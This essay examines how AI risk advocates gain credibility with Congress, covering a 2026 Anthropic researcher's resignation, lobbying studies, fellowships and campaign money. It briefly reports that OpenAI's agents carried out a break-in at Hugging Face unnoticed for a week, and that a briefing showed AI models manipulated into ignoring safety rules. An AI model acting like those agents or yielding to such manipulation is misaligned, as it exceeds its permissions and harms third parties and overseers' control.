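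Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believed, so they could confirm or deny it. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their developers' aims, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, but said current models posed relatively little risk. His claim is somewhat milder than Coxon's and has a later deadline.

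The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill. LaCasse reports that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill, which the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But LaCasse was summarizing a Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), which calls the bill "in-the-works" and says only that the warnings made some lawmakers pay attention. Staff had a draft ready for outside comment within two days of the resignation, so the senators had probably started earlier.

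Several other proposals were clearly older than Coxon's resignation.

| Date in 2026 | What members of Congress did |
|---|---|
| June | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan asked for comments on their draft framework for advanced models |
| July 23 | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the break-in |
| September 3 | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence |
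| September 8 | Coxon resigned |
| September 9 | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, and Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| September 16 | Hinton and two other experts briefed members at Sanders's invitation |
| September 23 | Sanders presented his bill, which would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Coxon probably affected the timing more than the content. Gottheimer and Lawler cited the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for their bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), but they announced it the day after his thread. Hawley's letter contained 16 questions about the same break-in, which had been public for weeks. The bill and the letter could both have been in preparation already. The rest of that Wednesday is harder to explain without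 Coxon. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes Ro Khanna calling for a new federal regulator, Anna Paulina Luna proposing a special session on AI, and Chris Van Hollen urging talks with China.

The attention did not produce a law before the election. The House had one week of business left before November, and the Senate had about three. Speaker Mike Johnson said legislation could not be rushed, and Trump suggested he would not sign new rules. On September 24, Republican senator Todd Young was still pressing the White House for more oversight (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Five days later, when AI executives visited Trump, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described Johnson as pledging "steady hands" but no legislation.

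### Whom the senators called

The most visible invitations in September give little support to the idea that, when an issue gets attention, offices turn to groups that have already earned credibility with them. Sanders asked three experts to brief senators privately on September 16, citing Coxon's post in his letter to colleagues. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) names them as Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on METR's investigation of the break-in.

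Hinton's fame came from his research. Cotra could offer something newer, an investigation that METR had published only three weeks earlier. Of the three, only Tegmark came from an organization with a known lobbying operation, the Future of Life Institute. A prior relationship may therefore have helped him, but he is also a well-known MIT professor. Sanders already wanted a pause on AI development when he invited them. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict this kind of invitation, in which a legislator seeks help from people who share his goal.

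Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attended the briefing, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), which cites NBC News. Others may have stayed away because Sanders was the host, because they distrust scientists more than Democrats do, or because they were busy. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told reporters afterward that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington. Attendance by one Republican senator is not much of a breakthrough, although Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bill of their own.

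Drafting is a better test, and the evidence from it slightly favours groups with existing contacts. By September 10, two days after Coxon resigned, AI companies and public advocacy groups were already giving staff feedback on the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill. The text was not public, so someone must have given these groups a copy. Offices usually share unreleased drafts with people they know, or at least people known to someone they know. But Gold doesn't name the groups or say who approached whom, and a draft can reach strangers through forwarding. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* quotes a lobbyist involved in the negotiations but does not identify the lobbyist's client.

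Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders on the day of Hinton's briefing (ARI, 2026). The signatories included established AI risk groups, such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and broader ones such as Consumer Reports. Their letter doesn't show whether the Senate wanted their advice. They asked for safety standards set by the government, independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Five days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the gravest risks. The groups may have failed to win the point about state laws in private, or they may have been helping negotiators who agreed with them.

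House Democrats were meanwhile considering a select committee on AI that could subpoena witnesses. Ted Lieu and Bill Foster led the push, and LaCasse reports that Hakeem Jeffries was open to it. Foster had toured the Center for AI Policy's demonstrations the year before, so that kind of slow work may have helped win his support, though he may have needed no encouragement. Democrats will control the House from January, but those already on committees that oversee AI may not want to share that oversight with a new committee.

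An AI advocacy group did get one invitation before the break-in. In April 2026, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network spoke at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable alongside a law professor, a think tank founder and company executives. Beall used to work at the Pentagon, so the members may have invited him as much for that experience as for his group's work.

### AI companies as messengers

The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefings covered their new models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, and what this meant for power grids and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had withheld its model from the public because of this ability, and OpenAI was releasing its own in stages. OpenAI said it had held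 several briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

The companies therefore have both kinds of credibility. Their staff see the same aides repeatedly and can tell Congress things that nobody else can, such as what an unreleased model did in testing. Hawley and Blumenthal sent their questions about the break-in to Sam Altman because OpenAI had the records. But a company's inside knowledge has limits, as OpenAI showed when it took a week to notice what its agents were doing.

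A company also gains when Congress believes some of its warnings. When it announces that a model is too dangerous to release, it also tells customers that the model is powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a large developer to meet than for a smaller one. An admission of failure is more convincing. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in brought it a Senate investigation, so an aide has little reason to suspect that the company invented the story to sell software. An aide could reasonably test each claim by asking what the company would lose if Congress believed it.

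Members can sometimes judge the evidence for themselves. At another briefing in April, House Homeland Security members saw how people could manipulate AI models into ignoring their safety rules and use them to help carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". A demonstration like this requires less trust than a classified summary, although whoever prepares it still chooses which answers to show.

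The companies' influence on the Senate bill was clearer than that of any nonprofit. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying Punchbowl News, reports that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, meaning orders to stop an activity. The senators may have trusted Anthropic's technical judgment or may have wanted to avoid a public fight with a major developer. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks in mid-September. When two leading companies disagree like this, staff at least have a way to check what each one says.

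Outsiders find it harder to check a company's claims when it makes them in private. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize the nine closed forums on AI that Chuck Schumer organized in 2023, which gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. They argue that neither the public nor the press could assess what the executives said. Their criticism is unsurprising, since both had objected to the forums at the time, and Schumer blamed Republicans for the failure of the legislation that followed. Still, opponents cannot correct a false claim that they never heard. That applies to Hinton's closed briefing too, though he repeated his main points to reporters. Privacy is justified for details of unpatched security flaws, because publishing them would help attackers.

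### When the messenger becomes the issue

Opponents soon tried to discredit Coxon. Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", but he and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Hindustan Times reports that the nonprofits have some ties to Anthropic staff but gives no evidence of coordination, and Coxon said the decision was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Someone with no record in Washington has few people there who can vouch for his motives.

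His words also changed as others repeated them. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", or around 2030, but WLRN quoted him as saying AI could kill everyone "in a decade". An aide who copied that version into a memo would have put his deadline about six years too late. That difference matters to an office deciding whether a bill can wait for the next Congress.

Company heads are less dependable messengers than scientists because their companies oppose some bills. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in California the following year. The statement did not endorse any particular law, so the two positions were consistent, but a legislator who had voted for SB 1047 because of Altman's signature would have felt misled. In September 2026 Sanders cited Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who had all agreed that AI development should slow down, and then asked for a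 pause and a ban on superintelligence. In Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* he says their position is "a start, but it's not enough". Anyone who cites company heads this way should make clear where their agreement ends.

Even some supporters of regulation distrust the executives. At a Washington gathering in favour of stricter rules on September 15, Steve Bannon accused the company heads of wanting the public to bear AI's risks while they kept the profits, according to The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026). Trump thought it suspicious that business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. Citing the executives might therefore hurt an advocate in offices that follow either man.

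Famous experts also disagree with each other. At the April roundtable, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought people might be engineering their own destruction. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) records the think tank founder Robert Atkinson telling members, "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he also wanted the government to fund safety research. A member who relies on names alone can't choose between Atkinson and Hinton, who has called estimates above 10% for extinction within ten years not unreasonable. Sanders tries to avoid this problem by asking, as TRT Haber's *ABD'li Senatör Sanders* reports, what would follow if the true figure were only 5% or 3%. That is a reason to take precautions without settling which expert is right, but an office would still have to decide how expensive the precautions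 should be.

A famous name is of little use once an aide starts writing the bill. In mid-September the Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not determine what would count as reasonable. The negotiators also had to decide whether the commerce secretary could send in auditors, what role courts would have in blocking a model, and which state laws the bill would override. Hinton's Nobel Prize doesn't qualify him to answer any of these questions. The aide needs a lawyer who knows how judges treat such duties and an engineer who knows which tests would work, and both must be available again when the text changes.

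### One resignation against 406 meetings

Coxon may nevertheless have achieved more in a day than most advocates do in years. He had no lobbyists or appointments, but his thread led a Republican committee chair to discuss human extinction on daytime television. The Center for AI Policy held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, and none of them is known to have had that result. An AI risk group could reasonably conclude that it should spend less on meetings and more on legal help for company employees who want to speak out.

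But Coxon's case was unusual. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI, where both had worked on safety. William Saunders also resigned from OpenAI, and he testified to senators in 2024. None of these departures led to a comparable week of proposals in Congress. Coxon resigned less than two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company, and his colleagues backed him publicly. The same thread in 2024 might have led only to a few articles and an invitation to testify. A group that relies on insiders can't control when they resign or whether anyone will be paying attention.

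He also did not give Congress a bill. His thread mentioned a pause as a possible solution, but most members who responded promoted proposals that they or their colleagues had already prepared. Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" in favour of the AI Kill Switch Act, which he and Moran had introduced seven weeks earlier.

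## Hiring former staff and placing experts in legislative offices

A group with no record in Washington can hire someone who has one. A former legislative director knows who handles AI for each member of a committee, and some of those aides will return her call because they once worked with her. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) quotes a 2006 speech by John Boehner, who became Speaker of the House in 2011. He said that many lobbyists were complete mysteries to members, and that without long-standing personal relationships "there is no way for us to tell the difference" between the honest ones and the others.

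If Boehner was right, a good hire brings a group credibility that it would otherwise need years to earn, but the group may lose that credibility when the hire leaves for another job.

### Whether clients pay for contacts or knowledge

Bertrand and colleagues used the prices of lobbying contracts to find out which of a lobbyist's assets clients value. Their data cover about 37,000 federal lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They had no record of friendships, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had given money to that politician's campaign. The median donation was $500, and they found no sign that lobbyists gave more to politicians who were gaining power. The measure misses many close ties, though. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to that relative.

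They counted lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, was on the same issue. This measures concentration more than knowledge, so it could include a novice with one client and exclude a virologist who lobbied on ten subjects.

The table shows how much more clients paid when an outside lobbying firm's report listed lobbyists with each asset. The comparison adjusts for the report's issues, year and number of lobbyists.

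| Who worked on the report | Difference in its value |
|---|---|
| At least one specialist in an issue it covered | 3 to 5% more |
| At least one lobbyist connected to a politician working on such an issue | 8 to 10% more |
| Former members of Congress only | About 12% more |

The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added $5,000 to $6,300. For a busy lobbyist, this came to more than $116,000 a year across all reports. Bertrand and colleagues also estimated that individual lobbyists with at least five connections were worth 6 to 10% more, but found no premium for specialists.

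Expertise may be cheap because lobbying firms can bring in experts from industry or universities when they need them, as Bertrand and colleagues suggest. They also found that when spending on an issue rose, most of the new lobbyists were not specialists in it, and the specialists' average revenue did not increase. The recent rush into AI lobbying has probably followed the same pattern. An aide can't tell from "AI" on a disclosure form whether the lobbyist knows much about it.

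Specialists did seem to reach more politicians from the other party. About 26% of the specialists connected to a typical politician belonged to the opposing party, compared with 17% of the non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues read this as a sign that politicians will listen to an opponent who knows the subject, which would be good news for technically strong AI risk groups. But the connections are measured by donations, which reflect the lobbyist's choice of whom to support and don't show whom the politician chose to hear. Specialists from the opposing party also made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59.1%.

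Clients may pay more for connected lobbyists because politicians believe them. Bertrand and colleagues think this is likely, but they also mention political savvy and knowledge of a politician's constituents as possible reasons. Contract prices can't show whether clients are paying for any of these or just for access. Prices also depend on which party holds power. Lobbyists with Republican ties brought in up to 30% more than those with Democratic ties in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, and the gap narrowed after Democrats won Congress. Former Democratic aides will therefore probably be most expensive in early 2027, when AI risk groups most want to hire them.

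### The value of old colleagues

An aide leaves Congress with far more former colleagues than former bosses. McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, estimated what those colleagues are worth to an aide who becomes a lobbyist. He matched employment records to lobbying disclosures from 2000 to 2016. For each of 2,524 former aides, he counted the people who had shared a congressional office with the aide and still worked in Congress during the aide's first year as a lobbyist. He then compared this number with the value of the contracts the aide worked on as a lobbyist.

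After allowing for job title, years in Congress and the importance of the offices, his result is roughly:

ratio of predicted revenues = (larger number of contacts ÷ smaller number of contacts)^0.27

A lobbyist with 128 contacts would bring in about 18% more than one with 70, because (128 ÷ 70)^0.27 is about 1.18. Another 58 contacts would add only about 7% for a lobbyist who already has 200. McCrain also found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of offices a lobbyist could reach through former colleagues predicted about $60,000 a year more than a direct tie to a senator did.

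This fits the fact that aides do most of the reading and drafting in legislative offices. It also weakens the lesson of the study of departing senators, because a lobbyist with friends in thirty offices doesn't lose them all in one election.

But sharing an office with someone is a poor measure of trust. McCrain counts a colleague who would vouch for the lobbyist the same as one who disliked the lobbyist. Skill and ambition may also lead aides both to change offices more often, which adds contacts, and to bring in more revenue as lobbyists. McCrain's result held up in several statistical checks for this, but he acknowledges that nobody can observe skill directly. Together, all the factors he measured explained only about 12% of the variation in revenue.

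His sample also excludes in-house lobbyists, who work for a single organization, because their disclosures do not show how much revenue each one brings in. Most AI risk groups that hire a former aide put that person on their own staff. The estimate suggests that the aide's contacts have a market value, but it does not show how much they would help a nonprofit with one bill.

### What the employer keeps

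A former aide can teach her new colleagues how a markup works and which objections each office raised last year, and the group can keep that knowledge in its files. Her old colleagues' trust is harder to pass on, because nobody else in the group took part in the dealings that earned it. If she takes a younger colleague to every meeting, some aides may call the colleague instead after a year. If none do, the group loses her contacts when she leaves.

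A group that retains an outside lobbying firm is left with even less when the contract ends, because the firm's lobbyists take their contacts with them. These lobbyists usually have other clients and little reason to risk their standing for a small nonprofit by telling a sceptical counsel that AI could cause human extinction. They may stick to safer arguments, which can be wise but doesn't make the group's main warning more credible.

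The law can also delay the benefit. Since 2007, former aides who earned at least 75% of a member's salary have had to wait a year before lobbying their old employer in Congress. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff cluster just below the threshold, which keeps them free to lobby. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500. The median House legislative director earned less than that in 2024 and could lobby the old office immediately. A better-paid chief of staff would have to wait a year, and some old colleagues would have left by then.

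Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the most active AI policy groups in Washington, is led by Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat who served in the House from 2001 to 2005 and later held senior posts at the Pentagon. His title helps him get meetings, and he knows from experience what members fear about a vote. But he left Congress nearly two decades before he started the group. Even if only 15% of the aides he knew had left each year, fewer than 5% would have remained after 19 years. Some politicians stay in Congress longer than aides do. Senator Maria Cantwell, for example, entered the Senate in the same month that Carson entered the House.

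The group helped defeat the 2025 moratorium through the work of its staff and allies as well as Carson's, and there is no good way to isolate his contribution. Separately, he raises money for elections, which gives some offices another reason to take his calls and others a reason to be wary.

Companies and their trade groups hire most AI lobbyists, and they can buy much more of the same kind of experience than advocates can. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, which is not much more than the price of one average report in Bertrand and colleagues' data, even before allowing for inflation.

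Contacts in a particular office are also plentiful. LegiStorm lists 58 revolving-door staff from Cantwell's office and 55 from Amy Klobuchar's. An AI company and an AI risk group can each hire one from the same office. An aide to Cantwell may then hear opposite accounts of the same clause from two former colleagues she likes, and will have to decide between them some other way. LegiStorm also lists 80 from Susan Collins's office, who will lose their link to a sitting senator in January.

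### Aides who may want to become lobbyists

The prospect of a lobbying job can influence aides before they leave. *Exit Strategy* (Shepherd and You, 2020) argues that aides who hope for such a job use their time in Congress to show what they can do. According to *The Evolving Revolving Door Between Congress and the Lobbying Industry* (Lerner, 2019), political scientists Shepherd and You compiled records of everyone who worked for a member or committee from 2001 to 2014, identified 4,520 who went on to lobby, and compared members' actions with and without these people on staff.

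In the House, a member sponsored about 8% more bills for each additional personal aide who would later become a lobbyist, and about 4% more for each additional aide who would not. The number of significant bills did not clearly rise. In the Senate, there was no clear effect on the number of bills. Members who employed future lobbyists also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, two subjects popular with lobbying clients, and their offices gave lobbying firms more access. The rise in legislative activity was strongest in the aides' last term before they left.

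An aide who wants to impress employers would behave this way, but so might an energetic aide whom lobbying firms want for that energy. Lerner's example shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Representative John Carter of Texas employed four future lobbyists and sponsored seven bills from 2003 to 2005. In the next two years he employed two and sponsored four bills, but a member can introduce three fewer bills for many other reasons.

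If Shepherd and You are right, an ambitious aide has good reason to work hard on an AI bill and to get to know the companies that will hire AI lobbyists. AI risk groups benefit from that work, since a bill needs someone to push it. But few of these groups can match a company's pay, so they are at a disadvantage in competing for access.

### Fellows whom an outside funder pays

An employer may gain when an employee leaves to work for the government. Egerod and McCrain found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, when one of its lobbyists took a government job. A new contact in a congressional office was worth more than one in a federal agency. The firms offered these connections to existing clients as a premium service. Clients will evidently pay for a friend inside Congress, though they may overestimate what that friend can do for them.

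In a fellowship, a nonprofit recruits someone with technical knowledge and pays their salary, usually for about a year, while they work for a legislator, committee or agency. The office gets an expert for free. This is almost literally lobbying as a subsidy, as Hall and Deardorff describe it, except that the fellow takes orders from the office.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress on this basis since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is newer and concentrates on AI, biosecurity and other emerging technologies. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind much AI risk work, effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.)

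Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) counted more than a dozen AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Though few, they held unusually useful positions. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who led on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, and think tanks such as RAND.

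### The argument over Horizon's money

The critics Politico quoted made different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that people who dwell on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and would recommend the wrong policies. She also thought licensing would protect companies that were already large. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main funder Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, objected most to the use of an intermediary. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming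 from," he said.

The complaint about company profits is the weakest of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it four months before the article appeared. A fellow who promoted licensing to enrich Anthropic would have been promoting a policy that one of its founders publicly opposed. Moskovitz also said that he would put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's commitment to a view about AI explains its spending much better than hope of profit does.

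That commitment can still create a conflict for a legislative office. A funder that believes AI could kill everyone wants Congress to worry about that risk, and a fellow who shares the belief will probably notice different problems in a bill than Raji would. Stretton's rule would prevent the conflict, but it would also keep most fellows from working on the subject they know best, since foundations rarely pay for expertise in subjects they don't care about.

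Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He said its fellows had diverse views. Open Philanthropy said it played no active part in selecting, training or placing them. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer.

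Horizon's denial that it screened applicants for their beliefs was only partly reassuring. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, applicants who read this would have known what the funder cared about, and some who disagreed may not have applied. By the time of the article, the wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

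Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from it. Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since its first grant. Horizon listed fellows and their placements on its website, but an office could not easily learn how far the programme depended on Open Philanthropy's money.

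The fears about policy have not come true so far. Three years later, Congress had passed no licensing law. Even the offices that hosted fellows did not agree with one another. In 2024, Blumenthal still wanted licences, while Young said the steps the government had already taken on AI were broadly appropriate. Young's office had told Politico that its Horizon fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI, so his position is weak evidence of whether fellows sway their hosts. Still, a programme that controlled its hosts would have produced more agreement.

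The suspicion has lasted longer. When conservatives attacked Humans First and Encode in 2026, they again traced the groups' connections to Open Philanthropy.

### Whom the office learns to trust

A placement mainly builds trust in the fellow. Colleagues see the fellow's memos every week and find out, often within days, whether an answer held up in a meeting with another office. An outside advocate might need years to be tested as often. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full time, which is good evidence that people there valued the fellow's work enough to pay for it themselves. But an aide at the committee said the fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research, so the hire doesn't necessarily show trust in anyone's views on AI risk.

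Whether a fellow's good work helps the field depends on whether colleagues know the fellow takes AI risk seriously. If a respected fellow says openly that extinction is a serious possibility, the next advocate who raises it may seem less strange. If the fellow keeps quiet, as a junior person in a politician's office might sensibly do, colleagues will trust the fellow without connecting that trust to AI risk. The funder gains even less from good work in the office, since few aides would credit a foundation for a well-written memo. It benefits later, if former fellows take senior jobs and return its grantees' calls.

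Open Philanthropy also gave money to institutions that legislators already trusted. In 2023 RAND, which has advised the government since the 1940s, received $5.5 million for research on AI risks and $10 million for work on biosecurity. In the month of the AI grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He later testified to a Senate panel, and Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney later co-sponsored the bill on AI and weapons of mass destruction. RAND's reputation and Alstott's earlier White House job probably helped him more than any new group's reputation could have.

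RAND says that strict rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions, and nothing in the article disproves that. But Alstott asked the recipients of one email not to put the proposal, or his connection with it, on the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final. People who already suspected a hidden campaign would have remembered the request more than the explanation.

News about a fellow's funding can do damage even when every memo the fellow wrote was accurate. When Politico asked about the fellows, Young's office played down its fellow's part in AI policy, Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's did not reply. None of them accused a fellow of wrongdoing, but a fellow whose office won't publicly describe the job has become a political problem. Colleagues may reread the fellow's old advice and wonder whose interests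 it served. Other advocates then face the same question, including some who have never taken the donor's money, and the donor finds it harder to place the next fellow.

An office that knew about the money from the start would have less to reconsider later, because it could have judged the fellow's early work with the funder's interests in mind. It would also have an answer ready when a reporter called. Early disclosure will still lose the programme some placements, particularly in Republican offices that distrust Moskovitz's other giving. But a programme that hopes to send fellows to Congress every year is better off losing those placements than having a host learn about the programme's donor from the press.

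## Whether campaign money buys credibility or only access

In the summer of 2013, the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action asked 191 House members from the same party to each meet with about a dozen of its supporters from their district about a bill to ban a chemical. None of the members had yet cosponsored the bill. All of the supporters had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this to only a third of the offices. Kalla and Broockman (2016) chose those offices at random for their study, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

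The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar ideology, voting records, seniority and districts, then picked one office from each group to receive an email about "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with the phrase "local constituents" instead. Neither version named these people or claimed that they had given to the member being contacted.

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
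|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Offices that knew about the donations were only slightly more likely to agree to a meeting, and that gap could easily be due to chance. But they were about three times as likely to offer someone at least as senior as a legislative director or deputy chief of staff (12 of 64 offices, compared with 7 of the other 127). With so few cases, the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger.

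The experiment measured access, not belief. Each office named its attendees more than a day before the meeting, so it had decided before any of the supporters spoke. Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether a chief of staff hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors know more or care more about policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show whether better access changed anything. The proportion was the same in both groups, and several of the nine had never answered the emails.

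A super PAC cannot legally give to candidates, but it can spend millions of dollars supporting or opposing them. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a member might meet a donor partly to keep the donor from giving to an opponent. If identifying attendees as donors in an email can bring a chief of staff to a meeting, a super PAC that has just spent $8 million in one primary should easily get its calls returned.

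### Sam Bankman-Fried and pandemic prevention

Gabe Bankman-Fried, then a junior aide to a Democratic congressman, founded Guarding Against Pandemics in July 2020. His brother Sam, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded it. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, the group hired 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million on lobbying in 2022. That is more than 12 times the lobbying spending that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported the following year. Guarding Against Pandemics mainly sought $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in a large spending bill the Biden administration had proposed. It ran advertisements in the home states of Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, two Democratic senators whose votes were in doubt.

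The brothers also put money into elections. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* reports that Guarding Against Pandemics endorsed candidates in both parties, and that a super PAC called Protect Our Future then campaigned for some of the Democrats. Sam gave the super PAC $27 million, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried goes from toast of Washington to political pariah*. Another FTX executive started a fund for Republicans. Roll Call (2023) puts total giving by Bankman-Fried and his employees in the 2022 elections at $71.5 million, including at least $44.2 million to Democrats and their committees and at least $23.7 million to Republicans and theirs.

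Their best-known candidate was Carrick Flynn, who ran for the House in Oregon. Election Law Blog quotes a Puck article saying that Bankman-Fried had never met Flynn, yet his super PAC spent more than any outside group ever had in a House primary. Flynn lost. In Vermont, Bankman-Fried's political aides at first liked Molly Gray because she was committed to pandemic preparedness. Puck reports that they changed their minds after what they considered a poor video call with her, and more than $1 million then went toward supporting her rival, Becca Balint, who won. A politician who heard that story would have had reason to take the group's calls seriously, but no more reason to believe what it said about viruses.

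Bankman-Fried did get access. He testified to Congress several times, and Roll Call cites a Bloomberg report that he met senior White House officials at least four times in 2022. According to Fortune (2022), he also met ten times with the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the agency he wanted to oversee cryptocurrency, about a single application. These meetings seem to have been mostly about his business. It is harder to say how much legislators and their staff believed his pandemic lobbyists. The $30 billion did not pass, because Manchin announced in December 2021 that he would not vote for the spending bill. FTX did not collapse until November 2022, so the scandal can't explain that defeat.

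The money also drew suspicion before the scandal. The brothers had to tell reporters that Protect Our Future was about pandemics, not cryptocurrency. This was harder to believe because Sam had also donated to the two senators who wrote the cryptocurrency bill he preferred. Even an aide who didn't suspect fraud could wonder whether the next call would be about pandemics or cryptocurrency.

### What the collapse of FTX changed

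Guarding Against Pandemics lost its funder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and its founder, his brother Gabe. Gabe resigned, and the interim director admitted that the group's future was uncertain, according to ChainCatcher's *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic*, a translation of a Washington Post investigation. Politicians wanted to avoid Sam, and those he had supported had reason to, because prosecutors charged him with breaking campaign finance law as well as with fraud.

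Nobody appears to have asked congressional staff before and after FTX's collapse whether they trusted groups working on pandemic prevention or AI risk. People sometimes say that FTX discredited both causes in Congress because Bankman-Fried was the most famous donor in effective altruism, which may be true in some offices but is only an impression. Akash Wasil found aides curious about AI risk just six or seven months after FTX failed, which suggests that the scandal did not close doors to AI risk advocates, though aides might have been more trusting without it.

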